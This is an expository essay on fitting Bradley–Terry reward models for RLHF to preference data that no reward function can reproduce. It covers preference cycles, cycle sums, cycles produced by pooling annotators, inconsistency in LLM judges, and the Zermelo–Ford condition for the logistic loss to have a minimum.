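# Fitting a reward model to preference data that no reward function can produce

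## What it means for preference data to be infeasible

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems, mostly language models, on people's judgements of their outputs. Developers use it when a good response is easier to recognise than to specify in advance. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the basic procedure in three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow users' questions. They then collect human preferences between responses and train another model, the reward model, to predict them. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to adjust the language model so that its responses get high scores from the reward model.

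A reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns the network's representation of a whole response into one number. Mathematically, it is a reward function, a rule that gives each response a number, where higher means preferred. If a scores above b and b above c, then a must score above c. People's comparisons don't have to be consistent in this way, especially once developers pool the answers of many annotators, so a can win against b, b against c, and c against a. Developers fit reward models to such data anyway. The meaning of the fitted numbers then depends partly on how the data fail to match any reward function, and the word "infeasible" covers several quite different kinds of mismatch.

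### Pairwise labels and the logistic loss

Annotators mostly choose between two responses, which is easier than grading each one on a scale. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) describes the typical dataset as a list of triplets, each made up of a prompt, the response the annotator chose and the one they rejected. For a fixed prompt, each triplet is a label of the form "a over b".

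Inferring rewards from preference labels requires an assumption about how the two are related, usually the Bradley–Terry model from 1952. Under this model, an annotator prefers a to b with probability σ(r(a) − r(b)), where r is the reward function and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%. The probability depends only on the gap, so adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change it.

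Training then minimises the logistic loss. Each label "a over b" contributes log(1 + e^(r(b) − r(a))), with natural logarithms throughout. The contribution is about 0.13 if the reward function puts a above b by 2, 0.69 if it ties them, and 2.13 if it puts b above a by 2. Each contribution is minus the logarithm of the probability that the Bradley–Terry model assigns to the label, so the reward function with the smallest total loss is the maximum-likelihood estimate, the one that makes the observed labels most probable. A loss-based rule is any method that adds up a penalty, logistic or otherwise, over the comparisons and outputs the reward function with the smallest total, or just that function's ranking.

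A ranking or a set of comparisons is feasible if some reward function in the class under consideration reproduces it exactly, so feasibility depends on the class as well as the data.

### A consistent ranking that the class cannot produce

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) study linear reward functions in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*. The reward for a response is a weighted sum of its numerical features, as in a reward model where training changes only the final layer. They define a ranking as feasible if some choice of weights produces it without ties.

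Many sensible rankings fail that test. Suppose three responses lie on a line in feature space, with b between a and c. The features of b are a weighted average of those of a and c, so under a linear reward, the reward of b is the same weighted average of their rewards. An average cannot be higher or lower than both of the values it averages, so b can never be strictly first or strictly last, which leaves two feasible orders out of six. If the only feature is length, an annotator who likes medium-length answers best has a coherent preference that no linear reward can express.

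Adding features makes more rankings feasible, though more slowly than one might expect. With two features, each pair of responses divides the plane of possible weights along a line through the origin. Ten responses make 45 pairs, so there are at most 45 lines and 90 sectors, and all the weights inside a sector induce the same ranking. At most 90 of the 3,628,800 possible rankings are therefore feasible. For m responses and d features, Ge and colleagues cite an upper bound that grows like m raised to a power proportional to d, far below the m! possible rankings.

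A group's majority preferences can also be infeasible. In an example from Ge and colleagues, six responses lie at plus and minus one along each of three feature axes, and a seventh lies at (1/4, 1/4, 1/4). Three voters with feasible rankings all put the seventh response second, each behind a different favourite. It therefore beats every other response by at least two votes to one, and the majority preferences form a consistent ranking with it on top. But a linear reward function gives it a quarter of the sum of the three feature weights, which is at most three quarters of the largest absolute weight. One of the other six responses always has a reward equal to that largest absolute weight, so no linear reward function puts the majority's winner first.

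A computer can easily check whether a set of comparisons is feasible for a linear class. Ge and colleagues use linear programming, a standard optimisation method, to look for weights that satisfy r(a) ≥ r(b) + 1 for every comparison "a over b". Requiring a margin of 1 doesn't change which sets are feasible, because multiplying all the weights by a large enough number turns any positive margin into a margin of at least 1.

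This kind of infeasibility results from a limit of the class of reward functions and is not evidence that the annotators made mistakes. Adding squared length as a feature makes the preference for medium-length answers feasible.

### Comparisons that run in a circle

Even a richer class of reward functions cannot fit preferences that form a cycle. Suppose the data contain a over b, b over c and c over a, and some reward function r reproduces all three. Then r(a) − r(b), r(b) − r(c) and r(c) − r(a) are all positive. But they add up to zero, because each reward appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so no such r exists. The proof assumes only that r gives each response one number, so it applies to a neural network of any size as well as to a weighted sum. The same argument works for longer cycles.

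The converse also holds if the class contains every reward function. When a finite set of comparisons has no cycle, some response loses to none of the others. We can give that response the highest reward, then repeat with the rest, giving each a lower reward than the one before, until the rewards fit every comparison. So for an unrestricted class, a finite set of comparisons is infeasible exactly when it contains a cycle.

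Taken literally, this makes almost every real dataset infeasible, because one annotator labeling a over b and another labeling b over a is enough to form a cycle. The Bradley–Terry model allows for such disagreement by treating labels as random draws, so a 70–30 split between a and b is what we would expect from a reward gap of about 0.85. But the model cannot produce a cycle among the majorities, in which a beats b, b beats c, and c beats a, each more than half the time. Under Bradley–Terry, the probability exceeds one half exactly when the reward gap is positive, so the proof still applies. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) gives this pattern as one that the model cannot capture.

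### Preference probabilities and the cycle sum

If labels are treated as random draws, a reward function under Bradley–Terry has to match the label probabilities rather than each individual label. This is a stricter requirement than getting the order right.

If response a beats response b with probability p, the log-odds are log(p/(1 − p)). They are zero when p is 50% and change sign when a and b swap places. Under Bradley–Terry, the log-odds equal the difference in reward, r(a) − r(b). These differences add to zero around any cycle of responses, so the log-odds must too. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, call the total around three responses the cycle sum. In their example, each response beats the next with probability 2/3, so each step contributes log 2 and the cycle sum is 3 log 2, or about 2.08. Because the sum is not zero,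 no reward function matches those probabilities.

Xing (2026) proves in *Attention Limited Reward Learning* that a reward function matching every preference probability exists if and only if the log-odds add to zero around every cycle of compared pairs. The result assumes that the set of responses is finite, that no probability is exactly 0 or 1, and that compared pairs link every response to every other, directly or through intermediaries. Under these assumptions, any such reward function is unique up to an added constant.

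The cancellation already described proves one direction. For the other, we assume that the log-odds sum to zero around every cycle. We pick any response as a reference and give it reward zero. For each other response i, we choose a path of compared pairs from i to the reference and let r(i) be the sum of the log-odds along it. Every path gives the same sum, because going out by one path and back by another traces a closed loop, which breaks up into cycles that each sum to zero. If i and j are a compared pair, one way to reach the reference from i is to step to j and then follow j's path, so r(i) equals the log-odds of i against j plus r(j). The log-odds therefore equal r(i) − r(j), as Bradley–Terry requires.

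Sparse data can meet the criterion because it contains no loops to check. If annotators compare a with b and b with c but never c with a, some reward function matches the probabilities whatever they are.

In an equivalent condition from Pukdee and colleagues, the odds of a against b must equal h(a)/h(b) for some positive function h, and the reward is then log h. They also show that preference probabilities always fit a Bradley–Terry reward if, for each prompt, the winning responses come from one distribution and the losing responses come independently from another. A developer can meet this requirement by pairing the output of a "good" generator with that of a "bad" one. When human annotators choose between arbitrary responses, their preferences may not fit any such reward.

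A cycle among the majorities always produces a nonzero cycle sum, because every term has the same sign, but the sum can also be nonzero without such a cycle. Xing gives an example with three items A, B and C, in which the log-odds are ε for A against B, 5ε for B against C, and ε for A against C. With ε = 0.4, A beats B about 60% of the time, B beats C about 88% of the time, and A beats C about 60% of the time. The majorities form the ranking A, B, C, yet any reward function that matches the first two figures predicts that A beats C about 92% of the time. The cycle sum is ε + 5ε − ε = 5ε, which is 2. Xing attributes such a pattern to annotators easily noticing the difference between B and C but mostly overlooking the larger one between A and C.

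Data can be feasible as a ranking but infeasible as a set of probabilities. Enlarging the class of reward functions fixes only the failures caused by the limits of that class. Dong and colleagues show both kinds of failure in their example of 2/3 majorities. If the features fail to distinguish two of the three responses, the reward function must tie them and predict 50% where the data have 2/3. If the features distinguish all three, the data are still infeasible because the cycle sum is 3 log 2 rather than 0.

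### What Ge and colleagues had in mind

Ge and colleagues write in a footnote that loss-based "rules still make sense regardless of whether the inputs are feasible", but their setting is narrower than this sentence suggests.

In their model, every voter ranks all the responses, and they assume that each voter's ranking is feasible, reasoning that the features are rich enough to capture what voters want. The footnote belongs to the proof that a broad family of loss-based rules, including the logistic loss, can violate two basic requirements on how a ranking should reflect the votes. The proof begins with three responses whose features are (2,1), (1,1) and (0,0). Some voters rank them in that order and the rest in reverse. In the footnote, they say the reader can ignore feasibility at this stage because the argument is only about how the loss behaves. They add that these rankings are feasible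 anyway, and that the final example, with six responses, also satisfies the assumption. For that example, the proof gives explicit weights for both groups of voters.

Ge and colleagues call an input infeasible when it is a ranking that no linear reward function produces. Their inputs are complete rankings, which cannot contain cycles, so the term does not refer to circular comparisons or to probabilities with a nonzero cycle sum. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026), a later paper in the same setting, replaces complete rankings with partial lists of comparisons but still assumes that linear reward functions generate each voter's ordering.

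There is still a good reason to read the remark more widely. The total loss depends on the votes only through the number of voters who prefer a to b, for each ordered pair of responses. Each count is multiplied by the penalty for the reward gap r(b) − r(a). The loss can therefore be computed from any table of counts, including one that no set of feasible rankings could generate. Even under the paper's own assumption that each voter's ranking is feasible, the pooled votes can contain cycles and nonzero cycle sums. Another proof in the same paper uses five such voters, whose majority preferences form a cycle through four responses.

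Fitting a reward model to infeasible preference data makes sense in the weak sense that the loss can be computed. This does not establish whether the loss has a minimum or whether the rewards that attain it can be trusted.

### A three-response example

A small dataset makes the difficulty concrete. Annotators give ten labels to each pair among three responses, thirty labels in all.

| Pair | Labels for the first | Labels for the second | Log-odds for the first |
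|---|---|---|---|
| a against b | 9 | 1 | log 9 ≈ 2.20 |
| b against c | 6 | 4 | log 1.5 ≈ 0.41 |
| c against a | 6 | 4 | log 1.5 ≈ 0.41 |

Majorities prefer a to b, b to c, and c to a, so no reward function agrees with all three. The cycle sum is log 9 + 2 log 1.5, or about 3.01. The odds that a beats b are 9 to 1, and the odds that b beats c are 1.5 to 1. A Bradley–Terry reward that matched both would put the odds that a beats c at 13.5 to 1, a win rate of about 93%, but a beats c only 40% of the time in the data.

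If the last row were reversed, so that a beat c by 6–4, the majorities would give the consistent ranking a, b, c. The data would still be infeasible, because the cycle sum would be log 9 + log 1.5 − log 1.5, about 2.20.

With only ten labels per pair, the cycle sum of 3.01 has a standard error of about 1.4 by the usual approximation, so a cautious statistician would want more labels before concluding that the annotators' underlying preferences are circular. This uncertainty doesn't affect the total logistic loss, which depends on the observed counts whether circular preferences or chance produced them.

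## Where cycles come from and how common they are

Random variation in the labels produces cycles in preference data even when a reward function describes the annotators perfectly, so a cycle doesn't show that anyone's preferences are circular. We need to know how many cycles to expect from chance and how to recognize a real surplus.

### Cycles from chance

Suppose annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, responses a, b and c have rewards 2, 1 and 0, and each pair gets one label. An annotator picks a over b with probability σ(1), about 73%, b over c with the same probability, and a over c with probability σ(2), about 88%. The cycle a over b, b over c, c over a therefore has probability 0.731 × 0.731 × 0.119, or about 6.4%. The opposite cycle, with b over a, c over b and a over c, has probability 0.269 × 0.269 × 0.881, also about 6.4%. In total, about 12.7% of label triples are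 cyclic. If the three responses have equal rewards, all eight combinations of labels are equally likely and two of them are cycles, so the share rises to 25%.

Gaps of this size are realistic. *ELSPR* (Yu, Liu et al., 2025) cites an agreement rate between human annotators as low as 65.7% on open-ended tasks. Under Bradley–Terry, a reward gap of about 1.3 between two responses gives that agreement rate.

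The two directions were equally likely in this calculation, as they are for any Bradley–Terry rewards. The ratio of a cycle's probability to that of its reverse is the product of the odds on the three steps, and the logarithm of that product is the cycle sum. Under Bradley–Terry the cycle sum is zero, so the ratio is 1. An excess of cycles in one direction is therefore evidence against a reward function, but a large number of cycles split evenly between the two directions is not. In the three-response example, drawing one label at random from each pair gives the cycle "a over b, b over c, c over a" 32.4% of the time and its reverse 1.6% of the time. The ratio is 20.25, and its logarithm is the cycle sum of 3.01.

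This balance also limits how often chance can produce a cycle. The product of the two cycles' probabilities has one factor of the form p(1 − p) for each of the three pairs. Each factor is at most 1/4, so the product is at most 1/64. If the two cycles are equally likely, each has a probability of at most 1/8, so independent Bradley–Terry labels on three responses form a cycle at most 25% of the time. A higher rate would imply that one direction is more likely than the other.

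An analyst needs repeated labels on the same three responses to observe an imbalance directly. If each triple appears only once, the names a, b and c are arbitrary, so the analyst can't tell which direction is more common.

Repeated labels also remove most of the noise if the responses differ in reward. With rewards of 2, 1 and 0 and nine labels per pair, the majorities form a cycle only about 0.6% of the time. The two cycle directions are equally likely with single labels, but majorities of nine labels don't follow the Bradley–Terry model, and here the reverse cycle is more than twice as likely as the forward one. If the responses are exactly tied, extra labels don't help, and the majorities cycle 25% of the time for any odd number of labels per pair.

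### Cycles from pooling annotators

Some cycles would remain no matter how many labels developers collected. In the standard example, named after the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet, one third of annotators rank the responses a, b, c, another third rank them b, c, a, and the rest rank them c, a, b. Each annotator is consistent, but two thirds of annotators prefer a to b, two thirds prefer b to c, and two thirds prefer c to a. The example from Dong and colleagues has these same preference probabilities, which give a cycle sum of about 2.08.

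Any consistent ranking of three responses agrees with at most two of the three steps in a cycle. If every annotator is consistent, the three majority shares therefore add up to at most 2, and the largest majority possible on all three steps at once is two thirds. In the three-response example, the shares add up to 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 2.1. If the same ten annotators labelled all three pairs, consistent rankings could account for at most 20 labels in the direction of the cycle. The table has 21, so at least one annotator must have given circular answers. If different people labelled each pair, the one extra label could easily be due to chance.

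Random error makes this kind of cycle much harder to detect. Suppose Condorcet's annotators each follow the Bradley–Terry model, with rewards of 2, 1 and 0 for their favourite, middle and least favourite response. In the pooled data, each response then beats the next only 52.7% of the time, and the cycle sum falls from 2.08 to 0.33. An analyst would need about 450 labels per pair for that sum to be two standard errors from zero.

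The example shows that pooling can produce cycles but not how often it does. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that if three or more annotators each rank the same n responses independently and uniformly at random, a majority cycle becomes almost certain as n grows. The probability of at least one cycle is at least 1 − c₁e^(−c₂n), where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. The number of annotators can stay at three as n grows, although Dong and colleagues describe this as a result about a growing pool of annotators.

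Majority cycles become more likely as the number of responses grows. If three annotators each rank three responses at random, 12 of the 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 equally likely combinations give a cycle, which is 1 in 18. A longer list of responses can be divided into separate groups of three, whose orders are independent, so the chance that none of n groups contains a cycle is (17/18)ⁿ. This is about 56% for 30 responses and 0.3% for 300. The chance of at least one cycle therefore approaches certainty, but the expected share of triples that cycle stays at 1 in 18, or 5.6%, so a reward function that can't match every majority may still match most of them.

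Liu and colleagues extend the theorem to the case where annotators tend to rank some responses above others. Each response has a positive weight, and an annotator ranks the responses from the top down, picking each one from those that remain with probability proportional to its weight. The same exponential bound holds if the weights stay between two fixed positive limits, though the constants now depend on those limits and on the number of annotators.

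They conclude that, with high probability, reward models can't accurately capture human preferences. But their ranking model puts response i above response j with probability λᵢ/(λᵢ + λⱼ), where λᵢ is the weight of response i, and this is exactly the Bradley–Terry model with reward log λ. A reward function therefore matches the preferences of the whole population, and the cycles come from asking only a few people. If the weights all differ and the list of responses stays fixed, the probability of a cycle goes to zero as more annotators join. The theorem gives good reason to expect cycles in a small panel's majorities over many responses, but it doesn't show that the underlying preferences are circular, as they are in Condorcet's example.

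The simulation for three responses draws the shares of the six possible rankings at random, treating every mixture as equally likely. About 6% of the mixtures give a majority cycle. Real groups of annotators are not random mixtures, so this figure is better read as an illustration than an estimate.

A cycle also needn't affect which response ranks first. In another example from Liu and colleagues, three responses form a cycle with majorities of 51%, 51% and 54%, while a fourth response beats each of them with majorities between 51% and 53%.

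### Cycles within one person's judgements

One person can also produce a cycle by pooling several criteria. Suppose a judge compares answers on accuracy, clarity and tone, and always picks the answer that is better on at least two of the three. If accuracy ranks the answers a, b, c, clarity ranks them b, c, a, and tone ranks them c, a, b, the judge will pick a over b, b over c, and c over a. This is Condorcet's cycle with criteria in place of annotators. But this judge gives the same circular answers every time, so the three shares add up to 3, more than any mixture of consistent rankings could produce.

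*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which builds a preference model with a separate cyclic component, cites 1969 work by the psychologist Amos Tversky as evidence that people's preferences really do cycle. Psychologists later disputed whether such cycles are real. Part of the difficulty is that people change their minds. Someone who ranks the responses a, b, c on one day, b, c, a on another and c, a, b on a third will choose a over b, b over c and c over a two thirds of the time each, without ever holding a circular preference. Repeated choices rule out this explanation only if the sum of those three shares exceeds 2 by more than chance would allow.

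Uneven attention can make the cycle sum nonzero even when a person has a stable reward for every response. In Xing's model, the log-odds for a pair equal the true reward gap times an attention multiplier, plus a default that reflects factors such as presentation order. If the multiplier is the same for every pair, it only rescales the rewards, and the cycle sum stays at zero. In Xing's example, items A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0, but the multiplier is ten times as large for B against C as for A against C.

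Uneven attention alone can't create a majority cycle, because it multiplies a preference by a number that is never negative and so can't reverse it. A majority cycle requires a default that changes from pair to pair. If the default instead comes from a fixed liking for each response, such as a taste for concise answers, a reward function can still fit the data, though it won't be the one the developers wanted to learn.

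Annotators can also differ in how sharply they respond to the same gap between items. Xing analyses an experiment in which 25 participants made 31,854 comparisons between two rotated bars, choosing the one closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so the true gap in each comparison is known. For each step increase in the gap, the log-odds of a correct choice rose by 0.45 for the least sensitive participant and 2.70 for the most sensitive. If we pool two such people equally and ask them about three items one step apart, the cycle sum is about 0.70, although both follow Bradley–Terry and agree on the order. The task tests perception rather than preference, so the difference in sensitivity may differ in size among people judging text.

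### Why many datasets show no cycles

If a dataset has one pair of responses per prompt, the comparisons for that prompt cannot form a cycle, which requires at least three responses. The annotators may have circular preferences over the responses the language model could have written, but they compared only two of them. The reward model will still score any of the others that the language model produces during reinforcement learning.

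In RLHF, each annotator also sees only a small part of the possible responses, and only a few annotators see any given response. Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, contrast this with an election, where analysts often assume that every voter ranks every candidate. According to Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, each comparison usually has at most one labeller. The data then contain individual labels but no meaningful majorities.

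If developers collected one label for each of the three pairs, each from a random member of Condorcet's population, the labels would form a cycle a third of the time. Under Bradley–Terry, three responses with equal rewards would produce a cycle a quarter of the time. These rates are so close that the labels from a single triple provide almost no evidence about which situation produced them.

Collecting rankings removes cycles in a different way. A labeller who ranks four responses supplies six comparisons, and none of the four triples of responses can be cyclic, even if the labeller would have given circular answers to six separate questions. Numerical ratings also rule out cycles, though they can produce ties.

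Two of the datasets that Dong and colleagues use are Jester, which contains people's ratings of jokes, and Sushi, which contains their rankings of types of sushi. Each person's comparisons are consistent because they are derived from that person's ratings or rankings, so any cycle in the win rates must come from pooling different people's preferences. On both datasets, the part of the loss due to pooled preferences that no reward function could match grew as the reward model received more detailed features. Coarser features can hide a cycle by averaging the win rates of the responses they group together.

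### A test on human votes

Finding cycles that chance can't explain requires many labels on pairs that form loops. Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between the answers of two language models, provides such data if we treat the models, rather than their individual answers, as the items. Xing started with 57,477 votes on 64 models and dropped the ties (31% of the total). He then kept the pairs of models with at least 100 remaining votes and took the largest group of models connected by those pairs. This left 32 models, 74 of the 496 possible pairs, and 15,001 votes.

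Xing computed the log-odds for each pair from the votes. He then measured the cyclic share, the fraction of the log-odds' squared size, weighted by votes, that remains after subtracting the best-fitting reward differences. It was 4.2%. Noise alone makes this share positive, so he simulated the votes 2,000 times from the fitted Bradley–Terry model, with the same number of votes per pair. The cyclic share averaged 2.5% in the simulated datasets and was below 3.5% in 95% of them. Only 0.8% had a share as large as the real one (p = 0.008). A likelihood-ratio test comparing the fit of the reward function with that of unrestricted win rates gave almost the same p-value, 0.007.

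The result depends on how ties are counted. When Xing counted each tie as half a win for both models, the p-value on the same pairs rose to 0.06, and the effect was no longer significant once he also included pairs with few decisive votes. He suggests that the many uninformative labels obscure the effect. This is plausible, but ties are nearly a third of the votes, and a result that holds only without them is weaker evidence than a p-value of 0.008 would normally be. Changing the minimum number of decisive votes per pair mattered less, with p-values of 0.046 at a minimum of 50 and 0.008 at 200.

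The departure from a reward function is also small. The best-fitting reward function's log loss is 0.0034 bits per vote higher than that of the observed win rates, or roughly 0.0013 bits higher after a correction for noise, whereas a fair coin flip carries 1 bit. The largest cycle of three models is only about three standard errors from zero, which is unremarkable given how many triples Xing examined, so the evidence for cyclic preferences comes from the total across all the loops.

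The test rejects a single overall score for each language model, at least with ties removed, but it doesn't show that any voter, or any single prompt, has circular preferences. Xing notes that the votes combine different prompts and annotators, and that the platform chose which pairs to show. Suppose the prompts are split equally among coding, writing and mathematics, and voters rank three models in the order a, b, c on coding, b, c, a on writing and c, a, b on mathematics. The overall win rates will form Condorcet's cycle, but this wouldn't be a problem for a reward model, which sees the prompt and could score the answers to each one correctly.

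### How often language-model judges contradict themselves

Language models now do much of the comparing that people used to do, and they are cheap enough to run on every pair. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested two OpenAI models as judges on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of varied instructions. They chose four groups of three language models and had the judges compare each group's answers to each instruction in pairs. Judges often favour an answer because of its position in the prompt, so the researchers ran each comparison twice in each order and averaged the results.

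With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, 4.0% to 8.5% of instructions produced non-transitive verdicts, depending on the group. The rate was highest for three models of similar quality, as expected from noise, which produces more cycles when the rewards are close. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, the rate was between 20.9% and 22.9% in all four groups. Independent coin flips would give 25%, so the weaker judge's verdicts were close to random. Xu and colleagues similarly suggest that GPT-3.5-Turbo couldn't tell the answers apart and mostly followed its biases. They found that position bias contributes substantially to non-transitivity but isn't the only cause.

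These rates add the two directions of the cycle together, so they can't by themselves distinguish a noisy judge from one with circular preferences. Win rates averaged over all instructions are more informative, because most of the noise cancels. Xu and colleagues computed them for 20 language models with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge and found no majority cycles. They found a few when they used one call per comparison, with the answers in random order. The averages still departed from the Bradley–Terry model in milder ways, because the sizes of the win rates were inconsistent even though their order was consistent.

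Both judges are several generations old as of late 2026. The large gap between them suggests that stronger models contradict themselves less, so current judges may be more consistent than GPT-4-Turbo was.

Yu and colleagues report a much higher non-transitivity figure, 67.96%, for Qwen2.5-Max, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, also on AlpacaEval. But they measure something different: the share of responses to each instruction that belong to at least one preference cycle of any length. A single verdict can change this share greatly. If a judge ranks 14 responses in perfect order, except that it prefers the worst to the best, one cycle runs through all 14 and the share is 100%, although only 12 of the 364 triples (3.3%) are cyclic.

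Ties raise the figure further. If the judge's verdict changes when the two responses swap places, Yu and colleagues record a tie and draw arrows both ways. For example, a judge might reliably notice a reward gap of 2 but not a gap of 1. If responses a, b and c have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, this judge ties a with b and b with c, and prefers a to c. All three responses count as non-transitive because they lie on a loop, even though the only strict preference recorded, a over c, agrees with the reward function.

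## When the loss has a minimum

The total logistic loss adds one term per label, so a developer can compute it for circular comparisons as easily as for consistent ones. When the comparisons contain enough cycles, some reward function always minimizes this loss, but when they are perfectly consistent, none does unless something limits the size of the rewards.

### The shape of the loss

Let t be the rejected response's reward minus the chosen one's, so the loss on a label is log(1 + e^t). The slope of this function is σ(t), which rises from 0 to 1 as t increases, and a function whose slope never falls is convex. Since t is a difference of two rewards, the loss on each label is also convex in the rewards, and so is the total loss, which is their sum. Any local minimum of a convex function is also a global one, so a method that keeps reducing the loss can't get stuck at a worse local minimum.

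If the comparisons link all the responses, directly or through intermediaries, the loss also has at most one minimiser, up to adding a constant to every reward. Suppose we change the reward of each response i at a rate u(i). The second derivative of the loss in this direction is the sum over labels "i over j" of p(1 − p)(u(i) − u(j))², where p is the probability that the Bradley–Terry model gives the label. Since p is never exactly 0 or 1, the sum is positive unless u is the same for both responses in every label. When the comparisons link all the responses, u must then be the same everywhere, so the change only adds a constant to every reward and leaves the gaps between them unchanged. The loss is therefore strictly convex up to a constant shift. *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models* (Hunter, 2004) proves that strict convexity holds only if the comparisons link all the responses.

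Cycles in the preferences don't affect the curvature of the loss. Reversing a label replaces p with 1 − p, which leaves the curvature unchanged, so at any given rewards it depends on how many labels each pair has and not on which response won. Xing notes that the loss keeps its strict curvature when the cycle sum is nonzero. Requiring the rewards to sum to zero, or setting one chosen response's reward to zero, is enough to pick out one solution. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) covers a family of such constraints.

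A strictly convex function may have no minimum. For example, e^(−x) keeps decreasing toward 0 as x increases but never reaches it, and the logistic loss can behave the same way.

### The condition of Zermelo and Ford

Ernst Zermelo worked out the conditions for a minimum more than two decades before Bradley and Terry published their model. He wanted to rate chess players in tournaments where some pairs met more often than others, and he used the same formula for the probability of a win in *Die Berechnung der Turnier-Ergebnisse als ein Maximumproblem der Wahrscheinlichkeitsrechnung* (1929). The first half of the paper divides tournaments into separate groups of players to settle whether the likelihood has a maximum, according to Glickman's *Introductory note to 1928 (= 1929)* (2013). Statisticians overlooked the work until the mid-1960s (David and Edwards, *The Evaluation of Tournament Outcomes*,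 2001). Lester Ford Jr. published his own proof in 1957.

The loss has a finite minimiser, unique up to a constant shift, if and only if every way of splitting the responses into two groups leaves each group with at least one win over the other. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (Han, Lu and Xu, 2026) states this condition in terms of a graph. If we draw an arrow from the winner to the loser of each comparison, we must be able to follow the arrows from any response to any other.

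To prove the condition, we find the directions in which the rewards can move indefinitely without raising the loss. We start from any rewards r and change them to r(i) + s·u(i), where u is the direction and s grows without limit. For a label "i over j", the label's term in the loss shrinks towards zero if u(i) > u(j) and stays the same if u(i) = u(j). If u(i) < u(j), j's reward eventually exceeds i's, and the term grows without limit, roughly in proportion to s. One such label makes the whole loss go to infinity, because no other term can be negative and offset it.

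Suppose the condition holds and u is not the same for all responses. Then some response with a lower value of u has a win over one with the highest value. Moving the rewards along u raises the loser's reward relative to the winner's in that label, so the loss goes to infinity. This happens in every direction that changes the gaps between rewards. Because the loss is convex, the rewards with a loss below any given level therefore form a bounded region, apart from the constant shift, so the loss has a minimum.

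Suppose the condition fails, so that some group A never loses to the remaining responses. Raising every reward in A by the same amount then doesn't increase any term of the loss. If a response in A ever beat one outside it, the loss keeps falling as the rewards in A rise, so it has no minimum. If annotators never compared A with the rest, the loss doesn't change, and the data don't determine how the two groups' rewards compare.

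When labels form a cycle, the rewards of the responses in it cannot move apart without limit while the loss stays bounded. If rewards move indefinitely in a direction u, the loss stays bounded only if u(i) ≥ u(j) for every label "i over j". The labels a over b, b over c and c over a then require u(a) ≥ u(b) ≥ u(c) ≥ u(a), so all three values are equal. Two opposite labels on a single pair have the same effect. In the three-response example, every pair has labels in both directions, so a minimum exists.

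Zermelo also gave an algorithm for finding the minimum. It treats each reward as the logarithm of a strength and repeatedly replaces a response's strength with its number of wins divided by a sum over its comparisons. Each comparison adds one over the sum of the two responses' strengths. If the condition holds, the algorithm converges from any starting point. Han and colleagues show that a faster variant can fail to converge on data far from the Bradley–Terry model if it updates all the strengths at once. Updating them one at a time avoids the problem. So even when the loss has a unique minimum on strongly circular data, a developer's fitting method may fail to find it.

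### Why consistent data have no minimum

The three labels a over b, b over c and a over c are consistent, and rewards of t, 0 and −t for a, b and c match all of them for any positive t. The total loss is 0.75 when t is 1, about 0.013 when t is 5, and less than 0.0001 when t is 10. It approaches zero but never reaches it, so minimizing the loss makes the rewards grow without bound. The same happens with any consistent set of comparisons, because doubling the rewards of a function that gets every label right always lowers the loss.

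Adding one contradictory label, c over a, gives the loss a minimum. Reversing all four labels and swapping the names a and c gives back the same data, so the best rewards for a, b and c must have the form t, 0 and −t. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives tanh(t) = 1/(1 + e^t), so t ≈ 0.42 and the fitted rewards are about +0.42, 0 and −0.42.

The Bradley–Terry model estimates the reward gap between two responses from how often annotators disagree about which is better. If they never disagree, the labels show which response is better but put no upper limit on the gap.

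Even when no reward function can produce the data, the loss may not have a minimum. Suppose a, b and c form a cycle and a fourth response, d, loses to all of them. The cycle keeps the gaps between the rewards of a, b and c finite, but d has no wins, so the loss keeps falling as d's reward goes to minus infinity. A single label preferring d to any of the others would give the loss a minimum.

| Labels | Feasible for an unrestricted class? | Best rewards | Lowest loss |
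|---|---|---|---|
| a over b, b over c, a over c | Yes | None: the gaps grow forever | Approaches 0 |
| The same three labels and c over a | No | +0.42, 0, −0.42 | 2.57 |
| a over b, b over c, c over a | No | All equal | 2.08 |
| The cycle, and a, b and c each over d | No | None: d falls forever | Approaches 2.08 |

Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, show how to find which rewards diverge. They put two responses in the same group if a chain of wins leads from each to the other. Within a group, the fitted probabilities lie strictly between 0 and 1. If a chain of wins leads from one group to another but not back, the fitted probability that a member of the first group beats a member of the second is 1. If no chain connects two responses in either direction, the data don't determine the probability. An analyst can drop the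 labels between groups and fit each group separately. In the example with d, that means fitting a, b and c alone and recording that d always loses. Butler and Whelan recommend doing this before running an iterative algorithm, because the usual reason such an algorithm hits its iteration limit is that some estimates don't exist.

Real data can produce a loss with no minimum. Hunter used an extension of the Bradley–Terry model that handles rankings of more than two competitors to rate drivers from the 36 races of the 2002 NASCAR season. Four of the 87 drivers had finished last in every race they entered, so no finite ratings minimized the loss until he removed them.

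The fitted reward gap can also be infinite when the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right. With two responses and a true reward gap of 3, ten independent labels all favour the better response about 62% of the time, and the fitted gap is then infinite. Because the estimate is infinite with positive probability, Hunter warns against reading the usual standard errors as the estimator's true standard deviation. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* points out that an analyst can check the Zermelo–Ford condition only after seeing the outcomes.

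The 2021 paper therefore looks for conditions on the true rewards and the choice of pairs that make success likely. Many comparisons and a narrow range of rewards both help.

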